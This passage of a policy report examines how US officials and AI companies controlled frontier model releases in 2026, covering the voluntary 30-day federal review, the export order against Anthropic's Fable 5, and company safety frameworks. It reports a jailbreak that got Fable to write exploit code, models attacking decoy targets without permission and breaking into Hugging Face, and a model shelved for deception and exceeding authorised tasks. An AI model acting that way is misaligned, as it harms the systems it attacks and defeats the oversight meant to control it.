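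A second explanation has more support. On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior official told Politico that the purpose was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, "because they're American companies and this has been our policy". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) also quotes Anthropic's announcement of Mythos 5.1, where the company said it was coordinating with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access.

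The request was about which government tested models first. But if a company releases a model soon after the American tests, British testers may get it too late to influence its safeguards. The practice also seems to have affected OpenAI and Anthropic differently. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which was in the same month that Anthropic's omission came to light.

American developers can now give UK AISI early access again, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment. If the report is right, there is no longer a general request to hold models back. But officials made the original request privately and dropped it less than three weeks after it became public, so British access is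 not secure. As long as CAISI publishes nothing on new models, losing that access would also deprive the American public of a major source of independent test results.

### The case for voluntary testing

Government testers have expertise that a company cannot easily hire. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier that the company built to detect nuclear misuse with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal. Anthropic uses it on real conversations with Claude, and early data suggested that it worked well. Much of what a tester would need to know about nuclear weapons is classified, so a private auditor would struggle to do the same work. CAISI can call on similar expertise through its taskforce.

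The agreements also cause little delay. Testers can work alongside the developer's engineers for months, as UK AISI did through the launches of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and can keep testing after release. OpenAI argues that long collaborations can achieve more than one-off pre-release evaluations. The company benefits from an arrangement that does not affect its release dates, but the ChatGPT Agent case supports its argument.

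Another reason for the lack of delay is that the agreements give CAISI no power to stop a release. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that officials were not blocking releases under the May agreements, although the reviews could shape how and when models came out. A developer can release a model before the testers have finished, or after they have found something dangerous. CAISI can warn the company and tell other officials, who may have other ways to apply pressure.

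Participation also has drawbacks. A company has to share an unprotected model and details of its defences, and its staff have to spend time with the testers, while a rival that stays out faces no penalty under the agreements. OpenAI has nevertheless asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A larger budget would let the center test more models for longer, but it would not make developers wait for the results. Bills in Congress would give CAISI a role in law, but for now its work depends on the companies' consent and the administration's priorities.

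## The voluntary 30-day federal window

CAISI's agreements give it access to models before release but, as far as is publicly known, do not specify how long that access lasts. Executive Order 14409 set a window of up to 30 days and gave the leading role to the security agencies. Section 3 of the order gave officials 60 days to build the review process. They met the deadline but did not publish the process, so the order is still the best guide to how the window works.

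### What Section 3 says

The order, as printed in the Federal Register, assigns the work jointly to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and, through the head of NIST, the Commerce Department, but the order does not name CAISI.

Clause (a) keeps the May draft's classified cyber benchmark and its threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes "such a determination", which seems to mean deciding both where the threshold lies and whether a particular model crosses it.

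The clause does not specify who runs the tests. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a benchmark "against which industry may assess their models", so companies might run the tests themselves. They would then need staff with security clearances, and the government would have to trust their scores.

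Under the voluntary framework, clause (b) lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. The order gives officials no deadline for answering. Because the threshold is classified, a company can't work out the answer alone and has to tell the government about an unreleased model to find out whether it is covered.

If the model is covered, the developer can give federal agencies access for up to 30 days. The order calls for protections against leaks, insiders and misuse of the company's intellectual property. These protections matter because a stolen model cannot be recalled. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. Under Section 5, the order creates no rights anyone can enforce in court, so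 a company whose secrets leaked would have to rely on other laws or a separate agreement.

The developer can also work with officials to select the trusted partners. The stated aims are secure innovation and better cyber defences for critical infrastructure. Another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law takes as a sign that the administration is worried about organisations with weak defences. The order sets no criteria for choosing partners, and a rejected applicant has no way to appeal.

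Clause (c) repeats the May draft's disclaimer of any licensing power. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says this rules out an "FDA for AI", but that a workable mandatory system would need the benchmark in clause (a). Just Security, a legal affairs site, argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing anyway without a statute authorizing it.

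The disclaimer also covers only Section 3, and Section 5 preserves every power agencies have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, against two Anthropic models, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

### When the 30 days end

The order places the government's period before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" makes sense only if the government is itself the first trusted partner, and the Congressional Research Service and the think tank IAPS both read the clause this way. As with the May draft, most news reports imply instead that the government's time ends at public release, such as Cameron (2026), *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*.

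Mythos Preview went to partners on 7 April with no date set for general release. The order's wording would have let a 30-day window open on 8 March, counting back from the partner release. If the window had been counted back from public release instead, it would never have opened.

The wording also affects how long the public waits for a model. A developer that uses the whole window and then gives partners a month of early access releases its model about two months after it was ready for review. The release date depends on the developer's plan. If the testers have not finished after 30 days, Section 3 does not extend their access or stop the release.

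Officials may have changed the timing when they wrote the framework. They reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Submitting late makes the results more relevant, because early versions can differ a lot from the released product. But it leaves partners little time to use the model before the public does, unless the developer postpones the launch.

### Finished in August and withheld

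On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been complete by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. Semafor reported that these companies and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on 4 August. Both reports can be true if the three companies had seen a draft but not the final text.

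White House staff went through the framework with invited companies at that briefing. The AI Now Institute, a research group, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that uninvited companies learned nothing about the contents and that the White House did not plan to publish the document.

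The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and it doesn't require officials to publish either one. Asked about this, the official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The nonprofit Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act to request the framework and the legal authority behind it, then sued in early September to enforce the request, according to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The government soon handed over 132 pages. Protect Democracy shared them with the AI critic Gary Marcus, who judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

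The framework was still unpublished when Conner wrote about it in mid-October, and there is no sign that it was published or changed between then and early December. Officials could, however, have revised it without outsiders noticing while it was unpublished.

### What the framework reportedly contains

The fullest account is Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which relies on several unnamed people with knowledge of the White House meetings. The table compares this account with the order.

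| | Executive Order 14409 | Framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified cyber threshold | Closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Reviewers | Federal agencies, with the NSA's director deciding coverage | Officials from several parts of the administration |
| Version reviewed | Not specified | As close to public release as possible |
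| Security | Protections against leaks and insiders | High-security storage, limited staff access and detailed logs |
| Trusted partners | Developer and government select them together | Unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |
| After a bad result | No provision | Nothing reported |

The order defines a covered model by a measured capability, while the framework reportedly adds "state of the art" and "national security risks" without defining either term. A state-of-the-art model is ahead of most others, so the standard rises as rivals improve. A model released in 2027 might match the Mythos Preview hacking skills that alarmed officials in April 2026 but no longer be state of the art. If the framework's wording determines which models are covered, that model could go unreviewed.

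It is also unclear whose employees would face limits on access. Axios wrote only that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took this to mean the developer's employees. On that reading, the framework would restrict internal use of unreleased models, which most proposals for review don't cover. But the order lists insider risk among the conditions for giving the government access, so the limits may apply to federal employees instead. That seems at least as likely, and it would let a company use its model internally throughout the review.

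### The exemption for open models

The framework does not cover open-weight models. Three people familiar with the policy confirmed this in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The framework also says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once they are released, according to *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026).

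For safety, this is backwards. Review before release matters more for an open model than for an equally capable closed one, because nobody can recall an open model once it is out, while a closed model's developer can still fix or withdraw it.

The best argument for the exemption is that it currently excludes few models that would otherwise be reviewed. Open models do not yet match the top American closed ones, as Dahlkamp and colleagues note, so few would pass a high threshold. Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which have no reason to send unreleased models to the NSA. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. Officials have considered other measures against Chinese models, including trade restrictions and making American hosts liable for security breaches.

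These points explain why the framework cannot cover Chinese models, but not why it leaves out American open models. An American company could submit an open model voluntarily, just as it could a closed one. The gap in ability will also stop protecting the public if it closes.

It is also unclear whom the exemption helps commercially. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, an AI adviser in the Biden White House, thinks it could help Chinese open models, because they avoid a review that American closed models go through. Some open-model developers fear the opposite, that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Nolan found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model at all. The developers' fear will matter more if reviews become a selling point. The government has issued no public approvals so far, so a customer would learn of a review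 mainly from the developer.

### The only confirmed review

GPT-6 Astra is the only model whose developer is known to have confirmed a federal review since the framework was finished. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review a "productive process" in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) and stressed that it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it."

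Altman spoke on 2 September, 29 days after the White House briefing, so the review either took less than 30 days or began before companies had seen the final framework. An early start would fit Semafor's report that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already in progress.

Neither side has said publicly what the review found or whether it changed anything. OpenAI did delay parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards, but its 1 September account of the delay does not mention the federal review. OpenAI limits the model's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at first, much as the order intends for trusted partners, but does not say whether the government helped choose them.

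Other models have probably had federal reviews, since the White House asked for American tests to come before British ones. It is not publicly known whether those reviews followed the framework.

### The argument over secrecy

There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Once benchmark questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memory more than skill. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company was worried about contamination, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. A public government benchmark would have the same problem, and could also show attackers which weaknesses officials fear most.

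Developers also need secrecy. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the flaws red-teamers found. Few companies would answer candidly if rivals could read their answers.

None of this requires the government to keep the rules secret. On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They accepted that some portions might have to stay confidential, but wanted to see the standards, the requirements and how the process works. They added that Congress needs the same information to write its own rules.

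Americans for Responsible Innovation also compares AI with banking, where outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation. Bank supervisors publish the rules that all banks must follow but keep their ratings of individual banks confidential. The White House could similarly publish who is eligible, how to apply, how it protects a model and how long each step takes, while keeping the test questions and results secret.

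Secrecy most hurts companies that are close to the threshold but were not at the briefing. They have to decide whether to submit a model without knowing the terms, which Semafor calls a "complicated choice". Their larger rivals know the terms, and three of those rivals commented on the draft. This disadvantage is the main objection in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The direct harm to most small developers is limited because their models are probably not advanced enough to qualify. But they can't check that, so they can't give a firm answer to an investor or customer who asks.

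Favouritism is a larger risk. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes a hypothetical case in which officials secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. The order ties early access to cybersecurity, but nobody outside would know if officials ignored that purpose. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute has also criticised the emerging system, calling it "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's, as Nolan reported in August.

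Outsiders also cannot tell whether the review works. If officials find nothing wrong with a model, the public doesn't know how long they tested it or how high the threshold was. A secret review can still make a release safer if the developer fixes what the testers find, but it gives everyone else little assurance that the model is safe.

### Beyond cyber capabilities

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. This narrow scope makes practical sense, since Mythos had just shown how quickly AI could find software flaws, and the NSA knows the subject well. Early access also suits cyber risk, because a bank that gets a model before criminals do can use it to find and patch holes in its own systems.

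A model's score at breaking into computers is a poor guide to whether it could help someone make a pathogen. Adding a biology test to the benchmark would not be enough, because there is no biological equivalent of a software patch that hospitals could install within 30 days. The main useful responses to a bad result would be stronger safeguards or a later release, and Section 3 provides for neither.

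CAISI's agreements partly fill the gap, because its testers examine chemical and biological risks. The framework refers to "national security risks", which might include these, but it doesn't define the term.

A cyber benchmark also cannot show whether a model will attack something without permission. OpenAI set up decoy targets and gave its models some of the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of tests. GPT-6 Astra, by far the better hacker, never did. Astra would look more dangerous on a capability benchmark, but Sol looks more dangerous on this test, and Astra does again in UK AISI's supply-chain simulations. Reviewers need to test both what a model can do and whether it will attack without permission, but the order provides only for capability tests.

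The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, to AI security, such as protecting models from attack. The window may also open too late for a model that might act on its own, because the federal review covers nearly finished models, not models still in training. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring.

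## Case-by-case federal intervention

The rules of the 30-day window don't give officials the power to stop a release. But within a month of the order that created the window, officials had restricted two models by other means. They used a legally binding order for Anthropic's model and a request for OpenAI's.

### The export order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had the company's strongest safeguards yet against cyber misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI and private testers helped attack Fable's safeguards before launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being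 diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld, 2026) cites a person close to Anthropic as saying that the government had approved the release.

Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way past the safeguards. When asked to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, Fable identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to David Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused (summarised in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

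At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He forbade the company to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The law firm HSF Kramer puts the deadline at 90 minutes. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

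Officials gave several reasons. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Officials told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and one blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to it (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. These reasons call for different remedies, because Anthropic could fix a jailbreak but could do little to speed up the government's security work.

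Anthropic also disputed how serious the jailbreak was. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. The company had a large commercial interest in this conclusion, but the government has published no evidence against it.

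The order ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for tests. According to Anthropic, government researchers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, which Lutnick had treated as inadequate, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

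Few officials had to agree to the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed it and were not legally required to. S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to confirm that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said, adding that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks. When lawmakers asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

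### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, and Sam Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. The company thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect severe limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

The objections came from the White House's cyber and science offices, whose heads, Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, also had a growing role in running CAISI. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the administration wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. Officials reportedly considered it about as capable as Anthropic's restricted models, and OpenAI's results partly supported that view. GPT-5.6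 Sol, the most powerful version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, but in OpenAI's tests it did not build a complete working attack on the Chromium or Firefox browsers. OpenAI therefore rated it below "Critical", the level that Astra later reached.

On 26 June OpenAI released the model to about 20 organisations instead of the public. Officials had used no legal instrument, and it is less clear how tightly they controlled the list. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government about the partners' participation. But according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026), Altman had told staff that officials were approving access customer by customer. His internal message is probably more reliable, because OpenAI needed the officials' cooperation and had to avoid offending them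 in public.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced a public launch for 9 July, which ended the restriction after 13 days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called this a green light from the administration, but the White House rejected that description.

A week later, according to two people who spoke to CNBC, the administration had gone further and begun to decide which organisations would get early access to future models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) also reports that the White House denies approving releases.

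No third federal order or request to hold back a release appears to have become public by early December. OpenAI did delay another model in late September, but it did so because its own researchers had raised concerns, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety* (2026). There may have been other orders or requests that didn't become public. The public first heard about the GPT-5.6 request from press reports of what Altman had told his staff, and a company that quietly agreed to a similar request would have little reason to announce it.

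### When using a model counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for sending sensitive technology abroad. The department usually does this through published rules, but it can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by writing to it privately, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. It had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China before the Anthropic order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the tool as familiar but the order's breadth as unprecedented.

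It is hard to say what Anthropic was exporting. When someone in London uses Fable, the model stays on the company's servers. The user sends a question and receives text. Rozenshtein considers three things that the law might treat as the exported item:

- **The model's weights.** They fit the law best, because anyone who has them can run a copy. But customers never receive them. A control on the weights would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly.
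- **The answers.** Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which could include tools for cyberattacks. Some answers might qualify. Most would not, and Lutnick's letter restricted the models rather than particular answers.
- **Access to the running model.** This is what the order restricted, and it is the weakest fit. The rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend them to remote access.

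The order reached foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as exporting it to that person's home country. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that letting someone use a model does not release its technology, because the user never sees the weights or the source code. Commerce might reply that users can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a process called distillation. But the deemed-export rule excludes compiled software, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it, and it is hard to see why distillation should be treated differently.

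The regulation that Lutnick cited also looks too narrow to support his order. It concerns military-intelligence users from specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while the order applied to citizens of every country. He cited a second provision, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That is a more plausible basis for the order, but it does not settle whether access is an export.

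No court has ruled on the question. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order vacated but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department could therefore send the same letter again, although its legal theory remains untested.

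### What officials can demand without a new law

Officials can ask a company to delay a release, test a model with its consent, and set conditions when the government is the customer. They can probably require a licence before a company sends a model's weights abroad. It is uncertain whether they can also require one before foreigners use a model remotely.

Export law gives them no general power to stop an American company from serving Americans. Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users. The company has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, HSF Kramer notes. If Anthropic and its rivals find a reliable way to check nationality, a future order might not affect American users. Such an order would be less disruptive, but it would also be a poor way to stop a dangerous release, because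 criminals inside the country could keep using the model.

Sanctions law would be hard to use instead. It covers some cloud services, but Congress has barred the president from using it to control "informational materials", which could include a model's answers. A general requirement that companies get federal permission before releasing a model would almost certainly need a statute.

### The argument over de facto licensing

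The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has created a de facto licensing system without formally establishing one. Commerce forced Anthropic's models off the market, and two weeks later OpenAI accepted limits that it openly disliked before officials let its public launch go ahead. The think tank contends from this sequence that the first case served as an implicit threat in the second and in every release since. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, also concluded from the GPT-5.6 request that Anthropic was not a special case.

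Free-market critics reached much the same conclusion. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the Anthropic order as the mandatory preclearance that Executive Order 14409 had disclaimed, imposed with even less process than the voluntary framework provided.

In a statement to Axios about GPT-5.6, the White House replied that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. It added that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing and that tests and meetings with government experts are voluntary.

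This is legally correct about OpenAI, since no statute obliged the company to limit GPT-5.6. But it does not apply to Anthropic, which faced criminal penalties. Kessler weakened the reply further at his July hearing, when he was asked what would make the next company come forward. His answer sounds much more like a warning than an invitation. He said that firms now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order.

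"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of what happened in June and July. It is harder to judge whether the term still fits. Altman called the later review of GPT-6 Astra voluntary. No company is publicly known to have refused a review, and only a refusal would show whether officials were ready to act on Kessler's warning.

Companies could not rely on the government's approval the way a licence holder normally can rely on a licence. If Freifeld's source is right, the government had approved Fable, but Anthropic still lost the model three days after release.

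Critics also suspected retaliation. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In August, Judge Rita Lin found that label unlawful, writing that invoking national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Her ruling did not concern the export order. The administration also restricted OpenAI, with which it had no comparable feud, and this suggests that retaliation was not the whole explanation. It treated OpenAI more gently, but that may be partly because GPT-5.6 had not yet launched, while Fable was already in public use.

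Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both accept that the government should have some power to intervene, but object to officials using it without rules. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have taken similar action against Anthropic's models, and wants Congress to create a temporary power with disclosure and court review.

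### Fast, but unpredictable

Commerce took Fable off the market within hours. None of the voluntary arrangements can do that, and a review that ends at launch cannot address a flaw reported three days later. In Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer sets out the case for stopping access first and settling the technical dispute afterwards. That would be the right order for a severe flaw, because a universal jailbreak of a model as capable as Mythos 5 could do a great deal of damage before a hearing could be held.

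The Amazon finding does not appear to have been that kind of flaw. If much weaker models could produce the same code, withdrawing Fable removed little danger, while ordinary users and the security teams working with Mythos 5 lost their tools. Anthropic warned that treating every narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall would halt new releases across the industry. Officials had not published a standard for which jailbreaks were serious enough to justify a recall.

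Anthropic has since proposed a scale for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first measure. Companies should not have final authority over a scale for judging their own products, but CAISI could test and adapt it.

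Both restrictions ended sooner than a full 30-day review would have, although OpenAI's dealings with the government lasted about six weeks if the earlier previews count. The bigger problem for developers is that they can't plan for such delays. A company can build a fixed 30 days into its schedule, but Anthropic had no warning of when the letter would come or how long the ban would last. It also had no independent body to appeal to before the order took effect, and a lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the ban did.

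Dealing with officials case by case also favours companies with good connections in Washington. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, written before the Anthropic order, argues that large developers may prefer informal discretion, which they can influence, to legislation. The two companies' reactions count against this, since OpenAI said the process should not become the long-term default and Anthropic asked for binding rules. But OpenAI could keep a team of experts in Washington until officials were satisfied, which a smaller developer might not be able to do.

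Export controls are least useful for open-weight models. The rules exempt software that is already widely available, so the government would have to issue an order before the developer publishes the weights. A letter sent three days after release, like the one Anthropic received, would come too late to recall them.

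## Companies' own release rules and the White House accord

Federal officials are publicly known to have restricted two models in 2026. For the others, developers made the release decisions under rules they had written themselves. In its frontier safety framework, a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them.

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The twelve include all six companies that later signed the White House accord. California, New York and the European Union have since based laws on these frameworks.

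### From a test result to a release decision

In a framework, a company promises that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, it won't release the model until certain protections are in place. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is an example of this sequence.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a "Critical" level of cyber capability, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI decided that Astra had reached this level, so the framework required safeguards during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether such safeguards are good enough and advises the chief executive or a delegate, who decides.

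These steps leave a lot of room for judgement. Companies mostly write their thresholds in words instead of test scores, so somebody has to decide whether a result crosses one. A cautious company can treat an unclear result as a positive one. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons.

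A company can also change its own rules. If a required safeguard turns out to be slow or expensive to build, the company can rewrite the requirement instead of building the safeguard or holding the model back.

### Three frameworks compared

The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, with OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025.

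| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Includes automating AI research and developing new chemical or biological weapons | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research |
| Required safeguard | The company's own planned measures, with a published report on the remaining risk | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", during development too | Security against theft of the model, and a written safety case before wide release |
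| Who signs off | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Internal governance bodies |
| Who may change the rule | The board, after consulting a trust that appoints some of its members | Company leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Google |

None of the three requires an outsider to approve a release or a rule change. Anthropic's trust comes closest to an outside approver because its members hold no shares in the company, but the board only has to consult the trust.

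SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded all twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries, and gave them all low marks (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Most companies had not put a number on the risk they would accept or said at what point they would stop developing a model. Without such limits, it is hard to show that a company has broken its own rules.

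### Looser promises, more paperwork

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass persuasion as one of the risks its framework tracks. It also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that it said so publicly and judged that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Google DeepMind had written two months earlier that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In May, Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, about a week before the company had to meet that standard for Claude Opus 4.

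By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 and extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models, which most release rules don't cover.

Anthropic made the largest change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the company's first policy promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped that promise as a unilateral commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

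The argument has some force, but the old promise was valuable mainly because it would have held even when pausing hurt the company. The promise was never as firm as it sounded, though, because Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy.

In exchange, the public gets longer and more frequent explanations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks its case on misaligned models into eight main claims, so critics can challenge each one separately. One is that catastrophic harm from "unknown pervasive misalignment" is "somewhat likely to be mitigated", a frank statement for a company to make about its own products. The report also covers some unreleased models and includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment.

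This is more informative than just stating that a model is below a threshold, but harder to enforce. Anyone could have noticed a company releasing a model without a safeguard it had promised, whereas judging whether an argument of this length is sound takes expertise and access.

The rules have also become harder to keep track of. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy in the 29 months before February 2026, then five between 24 February and 8 July. The later versions revised the thresholds for AI research and for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic does publish marked-up copies of most new versions, so outsiders can see what it changed.

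### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

The best evidence for self-regulation is OpenAI's decision in late September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

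OpenAI gave up a planned launch, and no law or official is known to have forced it to. The federal 30-day review might well have let the model through, since the review's benchmark covers only hacking ability. OpenAI's staff could also test the model for as long as they liked, while Apollo had only three days with GPT-6 Astra.

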